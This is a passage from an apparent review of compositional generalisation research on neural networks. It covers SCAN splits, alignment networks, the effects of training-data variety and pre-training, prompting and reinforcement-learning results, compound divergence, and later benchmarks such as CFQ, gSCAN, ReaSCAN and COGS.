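The changes that had solved the earlier splits brought no improvement here. In "jump around left twice", the network has to alternate between "left" and "jump" eight times, and no single phrase in training requires eight alternations. Separating translation from alignment does not make the task easier, because the network already knows how to translate both words and the difficulty lies entirely in the alignment. Since the alignment is unfamiliar, the argument that the separation turns one unfamiliar problem into two familiar ones fails here.

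Adding artificial directions doesn't help either, because a lack of directions isn't the network's problem. A comparable remedy would need new words that could replace "twice" or "around". Auersperger and Pecina point out that alternatives to "twice" soon make the outputs absurdly long, as in "run around right thirty-seven times", and that it is unclear what an alternative to "around" would mean.

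In *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, Jiang and Bansal (2021) independently reached a similar result. They rebuilt the network of Li and colleagues as a Transformer, which scored 95.82% on the jump split but 7.66% on a split from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) whose training set omits verbs combined with "around left twice".

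When the network got "jump around left twice" wrong, it sometimes produced the actions for "jump around left", "jump around left thrice" or "jump opposite left twice", all of which were in its training set. In other cases it repeated the turn and jump 11 times, when "twice" requires 8 and "thrice" requires 12. Jiang and Bansal concluded that the network was matching the new command to a similar one from training instead of applying "twice" to "jump around left".

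### A sound assumption or a built-in shortcut?

Separating alignment from word meaning is a defensible assumption about language, since the effect of "twice" doesn't depend on which verb it modifies. Russin and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience. Patients with damage to Broca's area, a brain region involved in grammar, can understand "The girl is kicking a green ball", where the words alone show who is kicking what. But they struggle with "The girl that the boy is chasing is tall", where only the grammar shows who is chasing whom. Russin and colleagues expect the separation in the brain to be relative rather than strict.

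Some evidence suggests the assumption is useful beyond SCAN. Li and colleagues made a task in which a network must put adjectives in a fixed order, so that "push blue metal small cube" becomes PUSH CUBE SMALL BLUE METAL. In training, "rubber" appears in only one sentence. The network must represent both the type of each adjective and the specific word. Li and colleagues' network scored 100.0%, while a standard LSTM scored 2.1%.

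The evidence from translation is weaker. On Lake and Baroni's test with "daxy", Li and colleagues' network matched the reference translation in 62.5% of cases, and all its other answers were also correct French. That is far better than Lake and Baroni's result, but Bastings and colleagues had already greatly improved on that result with an ordinary attention GRU. On ordinary sentences, Syntactic Attention scored 36.8 BLEU from English to French, against 32.1 for that GRU, but 35.2 against 37.5 from French to English. So the separation didn't seriously harm translation, but it didn't consistently improve it.

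The less favourable reading is that these networks build in SCAN's shortcut. An alignment network has to work much like the pointer that Bastings and colleagues described. This suits SCAN because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, each SCAN word carries only one kind of information; "jump" names an action, for example, while "twice" affects only the arrangement of the actions. Their adjective task removes this simplification, but each of its outputs still translates exactly one input word.

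Ordinary language is harder to handle this way, because a word's translation can depend on the rest of the sentence. The French for "bank" is "banque" or "rive", and a stream that translates the word alone can't determine which is right. Other outputs have no source word. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) applied Li and colleagues' network to a task of turning questions into database queries. They had to add extra tokens to every input so that parts of the query language would have something to align with. The network did no better on this task than general-purpose ones. Furrer and colleagues observe that techniques inspired by SCAN are often tailored to it.

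Both readings are right about part of the evidence. The separation is a sound assumption for substituting one word for another, which the jump split requires. It does not help a network apply one modifier to the result of another, and the scores on "around left twice" show that networks can pass the jump split without this ability.

To pass the jump split, an ordinary network would have to learn from the training data that a verb's identity does not affect how "twice" works. The designers of an alignment network build in much of that knowledge, and White and Cotterell built in nearly all of it. A high score from such a network is evidence that the built-in assumption fits SCAN, but weaker evidence that the network learned the principle from data.

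However, alignment networks can handle "around left twice". Jiang and Bansal trained theirs to predict two extra sequences along with the actions. For "walk left thrice", the first is 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, which counts how many repetitions of "walk left" are still to come. The second is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which counts the actions left within each repetition. At test time, the network has to predict these numbers itself.

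With this training, the alignment network scored 100% on the split where it had previously scored 7.66%, and its accuracy on the length split rose from 0% to 100%. It reached 97.8% on the first of these splits with only 418 training commands. The numbers serve as the counter that a pointer needs to translate SCAN. The network could already point at words and translate them, but it had failed to learn how to keep count from the actions alone. However, Jiang and Bansal could generate the numbers only because they already knew how SCAN's commands divide into repeated parts, so the extra training gave the network much of the structure that the split was meant to make it discover.

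## What more varied training and pre-training change

A network without a separate alignment stream can also pass the jump split if its training data contain more verbs, or if it was pre-trained on a large body of text. Researchers disagree about whether such a network had the ability all along or whether the new data made the test easier.

### More verbs, the same test

In the jump split, a network can learn how verbs behave in longer commands from only three other verbs. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules as "walk". They removed some of the original commands so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared in training only as a one-word command, and the 7,706 test commands stayed the same.

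Both an LSTM and a Transformer improved as the number of verbs grew, eventually reaching nearly 100% accuracy. The Transformer did about as well as Li and colleagues' alignment network. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (Zhou, Jiang and Bansal, 2023) gives exact figures for a similar experiment in which the training set also grew. The table shows a small Transformer's mean percentage accuracy over five runs.

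| Number of primitives | Jump | "Around right" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 19.9 ± 10.4 |
| 2 times | 77.4 ± 17.7 | 73.0 ± 20.1 |
| 20 times | 99.7 ± 0.3 | 99.4 ± 0.7 |
| 200 times | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |

To separate variety from size, Zhou and colleagues cut the second-largest "around right" training set to the size of the set with twice the primitives, while keeping the larger set's wider range of words. Accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 73.0% for the less varied set of the same size, so most of the improvement came from variety.

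The added verbs have to appear in enough longer commands. The networks struggled when Patel and colleagues gave a tenth of the verbs 500 longer commands each and most verbs only one. When they spread the examples evenly over many verbs, a Transformer did well with 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

The kind of variety in the data also matters. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) generated 120 variants of SCAN, nearly all of about the same size, with different numbers of verbs and sentence structures. With ten added verbs, a Transformer got 3% of the "jump" commands right, and adding 90 new ways of combining a verb with a direction raised this to 14%. With 90 added verbs, it got 93% right, and adding the same new structures lowered this to 76%. In a dataset of fixed size, adding structures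 leaves fewer examples of each.

### Why more verbs help

Zhou and colleagues propose that variety makes memorising harder. A network can do well in training by storing whole commands or by learning rules. Every new verb adds commands to store but leaves the rules the same, so the network is more likely to learn the rules. In support of this, they found that repetition lowers accuracy even in a large dataset. On GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions about US geography, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 31.4% when the training schedule kept repeating the same primitives.

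Patel and colleagues found that as they added verbs, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs by three measures of distance. Zhou and colleagues saw the same shift. Along the main direction of variation in the original network's embeddings, "jump" was at −0.84, while "walk", "run" and "look" were between 0.02 and 0.75. With 20 times as many primitives, "jump" was at 0.41 and the others were between 0.45 and 0.75. A network is more likely to treat "jump" like "walk" if it represents them similarly, but this correlation doesn't prove that the shift caused the improvement.

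Another experiment by Patel and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause. They first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then trained it further on the original jump split. When they let all the weights change in this second stage, the model generalised very poorly. When they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the embeddings and the output layer, it was nearly perfect. The frozen layers had already learned what "twice" and "around" do, so the second stage only had to find a suitable embedding for "jump". An ordinary Transformer can therefore represent rules that apply to a new verb, but training on the original data does not produce those rules and can undo them.

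### Pre-training on text

Pre-training exposes a network to far more words than anyone could add to SCAN by hand. Furrer and colleagues took T5, a family of Transformers that Google had pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of English web text, and fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on SCAN. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last column is the average for three splits whose training and test combinations differ as much as possible.

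| Model | Jump | "Around right" | Length | Maximum difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, not pre-trained | 1.4 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 0.9 |
| T5-small | 84.1 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| T5-base | 99.5 | 33.2 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| T5-large | 98.3 | 46.8 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| T5-3B | 99.0 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| T5-11B | 98.3 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| Li and colleagues' alignment network | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 | 2.0 |

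Ordinary pre-training was enough to match networks designed for SCAN on the jump split, but it lowered T5-small's score on the length split from 19.4% to 10.9%. The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, scored only 2.0% there. On "around right", every T5 model scored below the 53.3% that a different Transformer reached without pre-training in the same comparison.

Furrer and colleagues suggest that pre-training mainly places similar words close together in the network's representations, which resembles the shift that Patel and colleagues found after adding verbs. Such closeness is necessary for using "jump" where the network has seen "walk", but less useful for replacing longer phrases or building longer commands. Furrer and colleagues could not tell whether pre-training harms a network's ability to build larger structures.

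### Words that are new only to the test

The jump split is designed for networks that have never seen "jump" in a longer expression before the test. This holds for a network trained only on SCAN, but the web text used to pre-train T5 almost certainly contains the word in many sentences. A high score from T5 may therefore partly reflect what it learned about "jump" in pre-training.

In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) controlled for exposure to words during pre-training, using COGS, the dataset of English sentences and logical formulas. In COGS, a word such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. The researchers replaced such words either with nonsense strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pre-training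 text, or with new tokens whose embeddings the model had never used. T5-base's accuracy on the whole generalisation test fell from 83.3% to between 64% and 69% with the nonsense strings, and to 32.3% at best with the new tokens.

Kim and colleagues also tested the replaced words in new sentences but familiar positions, to see how much of the difficulty came from the words themselves. The table shows T5-base's results on both tests, in per cent, excluding items with new sentence structures.

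| Held-out words | New positions | Familiar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Nonsense strings | 74.0–79.8 | 69.9–78.3 |
| New tokens, best result | 36.8 | 79.3 |

Nonsense strings were harder for the model to process, but it did about as well with them in new positions as in familiar ones. With new tokens, it scored more than 40 points lower in new positions. Under this second control, a smaller T5 with no pre-training scored 87.4% in new positions, while the fully pre-trained version scored 32.6%.

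The estimate of how much exposure inflates scores therefore depends on whether the control uses nonsense strings or new tokens. A nonsense string is closer to a person's first encounter with "dax", because its letters are familiar. A new token ensures that the model has no prior information about the word, but the model's pre-trained layers may also handle it poorly. Sun and colleagues extended the test and likewise found that replacing the words sharply lowered the scores of pre-trained models but not of models trained from scratch.

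Pre-training probably helps by more than exposing models to English words. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pre-training on other natural languages or on programming languages also improved generalisation on SCAN and COGS. Pre-training on protein sequences mostly made it worse.

The same concern has arisen for models that match images to captions. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues sorted artificial test items by whether their combinations had appeared in training. Accuracy fell steadily as more of each combination was new.

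A more direct problem is contamination, in which the test items are in the pre-training data. SCAN's commands and answers have been online since 2018, so they may be in the training data of any later model trained on web data. Kim and colleagues could search T5's training text because it is public. Outsiders can't do the same for most large language models, so they can't rule out that a high score comes from memorised answers.

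### What a prompt supplies

Large language models can also attempt SCAN without fine-tuning, using a few examples in the prompt. In 2022, code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, reached 99.7% accuracy on the length split with least-to-most prompting. Almost every network trained on SCAN had failed on this split.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains the procedure with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice":

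1. A first prompt contains eight examples of how to break a command into parts. Following them, the model lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. A second prompt contains 14 commands with their translations. The model uses these to translate the first part, "look right".
3. The experimenters add this answer to the prompt and ask for "look around right". They continue in the same way until the model has translated the original command.

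Least-to-most prompting removes much of what makes the length split difficult. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that the difficulty comes mainly from phrases such as "look around right thrice", which are missing from the training set. When the model reaches that phrase, it already has the translation of "look around right" in its context and only has to repeat it three times.

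The people who wrote the prompt knew SCAN's grammar, and their examples show which words belong together and in what order to translate them, much as Jiang and Bansal's extra number sequences did for an alignment network. Comparing the 14 translations with the more than 15,000 examples used to train other systems is therefore misleading. SCAN has only 20 rules, so 14 well-chosen examples can illustrate most of them, and the model had also learned from a vast amount of text and code.

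Still, the model applied the pattern to thousands of commands that were not in the prompt, with almost no mistakes. This is good evidence that a language model can carry out a composition one step at a time when someone has shown it how to find the steps, but much weaker evidence that it would find them on its own.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do not automatically solve the held-out splits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared two ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, both pre-trained language models from 2024. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce each correct output token by token, while reinforcement learning rewards it for its complete answers.

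In their method, the model produces eight answers to each training command. In the simplest version, each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. The method then compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the average for the group,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the mean and *σ* the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes answers with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. Fu and Liu began with some supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning alone was unstable.

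The table gives mean accuracy over three runs, in per cent. CFQ is a dataset of questions to be turned into database queries.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
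| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but usually by only a few points. A second version, which gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern of repetition, raised Llama's score on the length split to 23.4%. This is only slightly above the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni's best network achieved in 2018 and the 19.8% that a list of known phrases would cover. The low scores suggest that neither model could recall SCAN's answers from pre-training.

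Fu and Liu then checked whether reinforcement learning had taught Llama to find new answers. On the length split, the supervised model's first answer was right 11.0% of the time, and at least one of ten answers was right 23.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning with partial credit raised these figures to 23.9% and 24.4%. So the model's first answer was right much more often, but it could solve hardly any more problems in ten tries. The simple reward would be expected to have this effect, because if all eight answers are wrong, none scores above the average.

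Small networks trained from scratch have also improved without more varied data. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* describes a program that finds recurring templates in the training commands and replaces many of their words with numbered slots. A small Transformer trained on the result scored 47.8% on the jump split and about 20% on "around right". The preprocessing does part of the generalising, because the network no longer has to handle an unfamiliar word when a slot replaces "jump".

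### A hidden ability or a familiar case?

Patel and colleagues conclude that researchers had underestimated standard networks. They stress that the central condition of the jump split still holds, because "jump" appears only once in training and never in a longer command. When they held out ten verbs instead of one, the best Transformer still translated 94.5% of 77,060 test commands correctly.

Patel and colleagues do not accept every change to the training data. They object to methods, such as Andreas's, that create longer training commands containing "jump", because the network no longer has to generalise to them. They also object to making the output familiar. To show why, they changed the meaning of "jump" throughout the dataset from JUMP to WALK, an action that already appears in many longer sequences. A Transformer then scored nearly 100% on the jump split without any added verbs. This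 supports Lake and Baroni's explanation of why "turn left" was so much easier than "jump".

The opposing view is that adding many verbs makes the test a familiar case, because a network trained on a hundred verbs that behave identically has little left to learn about the next one. Auersperger and Pecina had the same doubt about their own artificial words.

However, three verbs are unusually few for learning what verbs have in common. The volunteers who learned "zup" already had a lifetime of language, so a network trained on many verbs is closer to their position than one trained on the original SCAN. Patel and colleagues are therefore right that the original score is weak evidence of what these networks can learn from richer data. The networks still failed to learn the general rule from the original data.

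The dispute also concerns which generalisations a test can fairly require. *COGS* (2020) found that increasing the number of training examples for each held-out word from 1 to 100 helped with familiar words in new positions but not with new sentence structures. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that such differences reflect deep properties of the tasks. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues consider one of the structural tasks ill-posed, in which phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test.

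Moisio and colleagues disagree, because people easily understand familiar structures in new positions. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, including ones with adjectives and relative clauses, but never the combination used in the test. A Transformer's accuracy rose from 1.7% to 92.4%. The same network did not improve when given more sentences of the original kinds. This is strong evidence that the task can be learned without examples of the tested combination, although the last 19 percentage points came from adding artificial phrases.

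They found that adding structures to SCAN raised accuracy much as adding verbs had for "jump". In their variants, "opposite" appeared in training only in "walk opposite right". They added invented words that arrange a verb and a direction in other ways, such as "ava", which puts the verb between two turns. With few of these words, accuracy on longer commands with "opposite" was close to zero, but with enough of them it rose to at least 60%. The improvement levelled off after 60 new structures. By then, the data contained every other three-step arrangement, and further additions were longer and less like "opposite". The network may therefore need examples that resemble the held-out structure, which gives some support to the view that variety makes the test more familiar.

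Auersperger and Pecina's networks failed on the "around left twice" split, where they had seen no alternatives to "around" in training. Words from these invented structures, such as "ava", could serve as those alternatives, but Moisio and colleagues did not test them on that split.

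## Later datasets designed to remove shortcuts

Several strategies earn high scores on SCAN because it has few phrases, each action comes from a single word, and a command means the same thing in every situation. Researchers have built datasets that lack one or more of these features. Most were hard at first, but some turned out to have shortcuts too, and others were hard for reasons unrelated to composition.

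### Compound divergence and CFQ

The jump split tests one kind of new combination, which Lake and Baroni chose by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers and colleagues wanted to test as many new combinations as possible while keeping the parts familiar. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In SCAN, an atom is one of the rules that generate a command and its actions. A compound is several rules applied together, as when "twice" applies to a phrase with "around".

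Compound divergence measures how much the mix of compounds differs between training and test. If compound *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the compounds in training and *q*ₖ of those in the test, the divergence is

*D* = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖᵅ *q*ₖ¹⁻ᵅ

with α = 0.1. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no compound in common. The same formula with α = 0.5, applied to atoms, gives the atom divergence.

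Suppose a tiny language has only the words "jump", "walk", "twice" and "thrice". The table compares one test set with three possible training sets.

| Compound | Test | Training A | Training B | Training C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump twice | 0% | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| walk thrice | 0% | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| jump thrice | 50% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| walk twice | 50% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Compound divergence | | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

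All four words are equally common in every set, so the atom divergence is always 0. For training set B, the sum is 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.79, so the divergence is 0.21. With α = 0.5, it would be 0.68. The small α makes the measure depend mostly on whether a test compound occurs in training at all, and much less on how often it does. Keysers and colleagues also give little weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one, to avoid counting it twice.

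To construct a split, a program adds examples one at a time to the training or test set, aiming to maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. On SCAN this gives a compound divergence of about 0.74, compared with 0.44 for a length split and 0.05 for a random one. The procedure removes the shortcut of relying on familiar phrases. Treating verbs as interchangeable, and likewise pairs such as "left" and "right", a random training set contained every command pattern in its test set, while the training sets of the three maximum-divergence splits contained 36%, 1% and 1% of the patterns in theirs.

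Keysers and colleagues also built a larger dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It has 239,357 English questions, such as "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?", which a network must turn into queries for Freebase, a public database of facts. By their count, 443 rules generate CFQ, compared with 38 for SCAN. Even ignoring differences in names and properties, CFQ has 34,921 query patterns, far too many to cover with a short list like SCAN's 102 phrases.

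The next table shows mean accuracy in per cent. A Universal Transformer is a variant that applies the same layer repeatedly.

| Network | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 99.9 | 6.1 | 97.4 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 1.1 | 98.5 | 17.9 |
| Universal Transformer | 99.9 | 1.2 | 98.0 | 18.9 |

Between these extremes, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. On SCAN it stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, while on CFQ it began to fall sooner. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11–22%. Accuracy on the length split was lower than its divergence would predict.

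Moisio and colleagues point out that the measure considers only the inputs or only the outputs, not the mapping between them, so two commands that require the same computation can count as different compounds. They also see a conflict between the measure and the evidence that more varied training data helps. If one doubled the size of training set B by adding commands with new verbs, "jump thrice" and "walk twice" would each fall from 5% to 2.5% of the data. The compound divergence would rise from 0.21 to 0.26, although adding verbs generally makes networks more accurate on SCAN. But the atom divergence would also rise, so this case lies outside the conditions that Keysers and colleagues set for their splits. Compound divergence may still predict well which splits of a fixed dataset are hard, but it doesn't explain why they are hard.

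It is also a poor guide to how hard a dataset will be for pre-trained models. The two language models that Fu and Liu fine-tuned averaged about 80% on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits. On the corresponding SCAN splits, which have nearly the same divergence, T5 scored between 11% and 34% in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but CFQ seems to have become the easier dataset, despite having far more rules. Pre-training may have helped more with CFQ's English questions and database queries than with SCAN's strings of actions.

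### Grounded SCAN

A pointer can translate SCAN because "jump" always yields JUMP. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) removed this regularity in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* by making the right actions depend on a simulated world. Their dataset, grounded SCAN (gSCAN), pairs each command with a grid, usually six cells by six, that contains an agent and several coloured shapes. The actions for "walk to the small red circle" depend on where the circle is, and which circle counts as small depends on the others in the grid. Objects of the two larger sizes are heavy, so the agent must push them twice to move them one cell. If the command includes "cautiously", the agent must look both ways before each step.

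In gSCAN, single words no longer determine actions, so a network can't succeed by aligning each word with an action and translating it. Ruis and colleagues argue that several methods developed for SCAN, including the alignment network of Russin and colleagues, could not handle gSCAN without major changes. They conclude that such methods "largely exploit artifacts in SCAN", but they tested only one of these methods, Andreas's method of recombining training examples.

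The table shows accuracy in per cent for their LSTM-based network, for the same network with Andreas's method, and for a later Transformer.

| Held out of training | LSTM | With recombined examples | Later Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 97.69 | 87.60 | 99.95 |
| Yellow squares described by colour and shape | 54.96 | 34.92 | 99.90 |
| Red squares as targets | 23.51 | 78.77 | 99.25 |
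| Targets to the south-west | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35.02 | 33.19 | 99.02 |
| Pushing squares of size 3 | 92.52 | 85.99 | 99.98 |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.70 | 11.83 | 22.16 |

The LSTM's 54.96% on yellow squares is an average over three runs with a spread of 39 points. Its 35.02% on "small" circles overstates what it had learned, because when a command gave both size and colour, as in "the small red circle", the grid always contained exactly two circles of that colour. A network that ignored "small" could pick one at random and be right half the time. The LSTM scored 53.00% on these commands, and Ruis and colleagues concluded that it had failed to understand "small" at all.

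The Transformer in the last column comes from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). Its encoder uses cross-attention in both directions between the words and the grid. Although the design is general-purpose, it scored at least 99% on five of the eight splits, but it made no progress on the other three.

Qiu and colleagues then checked where the agent ended up. It reached the right cell in 97.9% of cases on the "cautiously" split and 88.2% on the "while spinning" split, but it usually moved in the wrong manner. An adverb such as "cautiously" means the same thing whatever the grid contains, so these failures have little to do with grounding. They resemble the failures on SCAN's held-out splits, which also require a network to produce an unfamiliar sequence of actions. The high scores also required a great deal of data, as accuracy on most splits dropped markedly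 when Qiu and colleagues used less than about 40% of the 360,000 training examples.

### Commands with words to spare

A network can carry out many gSCAN commands without using every word. *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) examined the gSCAN split that tests "yellow square". An agent needed both colour and shape to identify the target in only 62.7% of test items. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%. On the split with red squares as targets, the agent needed both in 62.5%.

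These figures matter most when interpreting middling scores. An agent that ignored shape could still identify the yellow square with certainty in 26.6% of cases, and could guess in the rest. But the later Transformer could not have scored 99.90% by ignoring one of the two words.

Word order is also irrelevant in gSCAN, because each command has one verb, one object and at most one adverb. A reader could work out "walk to the red square cautiously" from a shuffled list of its words. SCAN doesn't have this weakness, since shuffling "walk twice and jump thrice" makes it ambiguous. Most of the objects in a gSCAN grid are also irrelevant to the answer.

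Wu and colleagues designed ReaSCAN to close these gaps. Its commands can have up to two relative clauses, as in "walk to the red circle that is in the same row as a green square and in the same column as a blue cylinder". The researchers also chose the other objects in the grid so that an agent that misunderstood part of a command would probably go to the wrong object. Some of these distractors differ from the target in a single attribute. Others satisfy only one of the two clauses, or would be the target if two of the descriptions were swapped.

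Even on a random split, these distractors greatly lowered the score of an LSTM-based network. On commands with two relative clauses, it scored 52.8% with them and 89.8% when Wu and colleagues placed distractors at random. A network that represents the objects as a graph scored almost the same in both cases, 96.9% and 98.0%.

Scores on the held-out combinations also fell, as the next table shows. The figures for Qiu and colleagues' Transformer on ReaSCAN come from *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022).

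| Network | "Yellow square", gSCAN | "Yellow square", ReaSCAN | Red squares, gSCAN | Red squares, ReaSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 55.0 | 50.4 | 23.5 | 14.7 |
| Graph network | 99.1 | 92.3 | 80.3 | 42.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues' Transformer | 99.9 | 96.7 | 99.3 | 58.9 |

Part of the drop may be due to ReaSCAN's longer commands. Still, near-perfect accuracy on red squares in gSCAN did not carry over to commands in which every word was needed.

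Sikarwar and colleagues raised the Transformer's average over ReaSCAN's seven held-out splits from 69.9% to 82.2%, and its score on red squares to 93.1%. One of their changes corrected a flaw in the data. When an object sat in the top left corner of a box, ReaSCAN described that cell by adding the object's vector to the box's, so a network had no way to match colours and sizes to objects. They found that their network scored 99.9% on every split when given the target's location, so nearly all the remaining difficulty lay in finding the target.

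To see how a Transformer finds it, they reduced the task to locating an object from a phrase such as "red cylinder". One attention layer with a single head was enough, even for combinations missing from training. Each word in the phrase adds to the score of every object it fits, so a red cylinder receives two contributions, while a blue cylinder or a red circle receives only one. This is a legitimate way to combine a colour with a shape, but it ignores word order. Phrases that relate one object to another required a second layer.

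ReaSCAN's hardest split turned out to be flawed. In the training commands, "and" always joins the second relative clause to the first. The test commands use "that is" instead, which makes the second clause describe a different object. But nothing in the training data shows that "and" and "that is" have different effects between clauses, and Sikarwar and colleagues found that their network treated them as equivalent. When they changed "that is" back to "and" in the test commands, 93% of the network's answers stayed the same. Its score of 27.3% on the split is therefore weak evidence that it can't handle nested clauses. When they included clauses nested two deep in training and tested the network on clauses nested three deep, it scored 85.6%.

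### Separate tests, output formats and random languages

Hupkes and colleagues created PCFG SET, an artificial dataset in which networks apply operations such as reversing or repeating to strings of symbols. A single score can hide which ability is missing, so they wrote five tests. One covers new combinations of familiar operations, and another covers inputs longer than any in training. A third checks whether a network treats synonyms alike, and a fourth whether it follows a rule rather than a rare exception. The last compares a network's answer to a nested expression with its answer when it receives the expression one step at a time, which can reveal whether it gets the whole right without building it from the parts. A Transformer did best overall, but it too lost accuracy on new combinations and lost more on longer inputs.

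COGS, a dataset of English sentences and logical formulas, covers a wider range of grammar than SCAN. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a Transformer scored 99.5% on the ordinary COGS test and 56.1% on the COGS test of new combinations. An LSTM scored 99.3% and 21.3% on the same two tests.

Some of this difficulty comes from how COGS numbers the variables in its formulas. Each number is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero, so in the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake", the hedgehog is *x*₁ and the cake is *x*₄. Renaming the variables consistently would not change the meaning, but the formula would be marked wrong under exact matching. A network therefore has to track word positions as well as meanings.

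ReCOGS, a revision published by Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts in 2023, replaced the formulas with equivalent ones that depend less on such details. Ordinary networks then made some progress on tests that had looked impossible for them, though the revised dataset remained difficult. The original dataset had therefore hidden an ability, which is the opposite of a shortcut making networks appear to have an ability they lack. Moisio and colleagues also describe the effect of incidental surface details as surprisingly large.

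Whether COGS's hardest tests are fair depends on how fairness is defined. A definition from 2019 is based on a hypothetical learner that works like a lookup table, storing each function in the grammar with every kind of argument it has received. A task is fair if the training data fill in all the entries that the test requires. Testing a new noun as a subject is therefore fair if other simple nouns have been subjects in training, but testing a new kind of noun phrase as a subject is not. Moisio and colleagues note that all three of COGS's structural tests fail this standard, but argue that it is too strict. ReaSCAN's split with "that is" has a more serious problem, because its training data support two interpretations equally well.

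All of these datasets reflect their designers' choices. Valvoda and colleagues reduced this dependence by generating transducers at random, which gave them many SCAN-like languages with known formal properties. By varying one property, such as the number of states, and measuring its effect, they found that networks needed about 400 examples of each transition. Such languages are better suited to studying how much data a network needs than to predicting how it will handle English, since a random transducer need not contain classes of similar words such as verbs.

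### Do the datasets agree?

If these datasets measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should do well on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with six models and 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, a set of human-written questions about many databases. For each of the 153 pairs of splits, they used Kendall's τ to measure how similar the models' rankings were on the two splits.

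Agreement between pairs averaged 0.22. Retraining the same models on the same split gave an average agreement of only 0.76, so Sun and colleagues counted anything above 0.7 as high. Ten pairs met that threshold.

| Splits compared | Mean τ |
|---|---|
| The same split, trained again | 0.76 |
| Two splits of human-written data | 0.54 |
| The same dataset, split in different ways | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, split in the same way | 0.32 |
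| Two splits of artificial data | 0.22 |
| One human-written and one artificial | 0.19 |

The source of the data mattered slightly more than the kind of generalisation that a split was meant to test. All four datasets have a length split, for example. Results on the COGS and GeoQuery length splits agreed moderately (0.54), but results on SCAN's were unrelated to those on the other three, with values between −0.09 and 0.01.

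Some of the highest agreement involved ordinary random splits. The agreement between GeoQuery's standard split, which does not test for new combinations, and Spider's split for new query templates was 0.84. A model's general skill at writing database queries may therefore explain much of its success on tests of composition.

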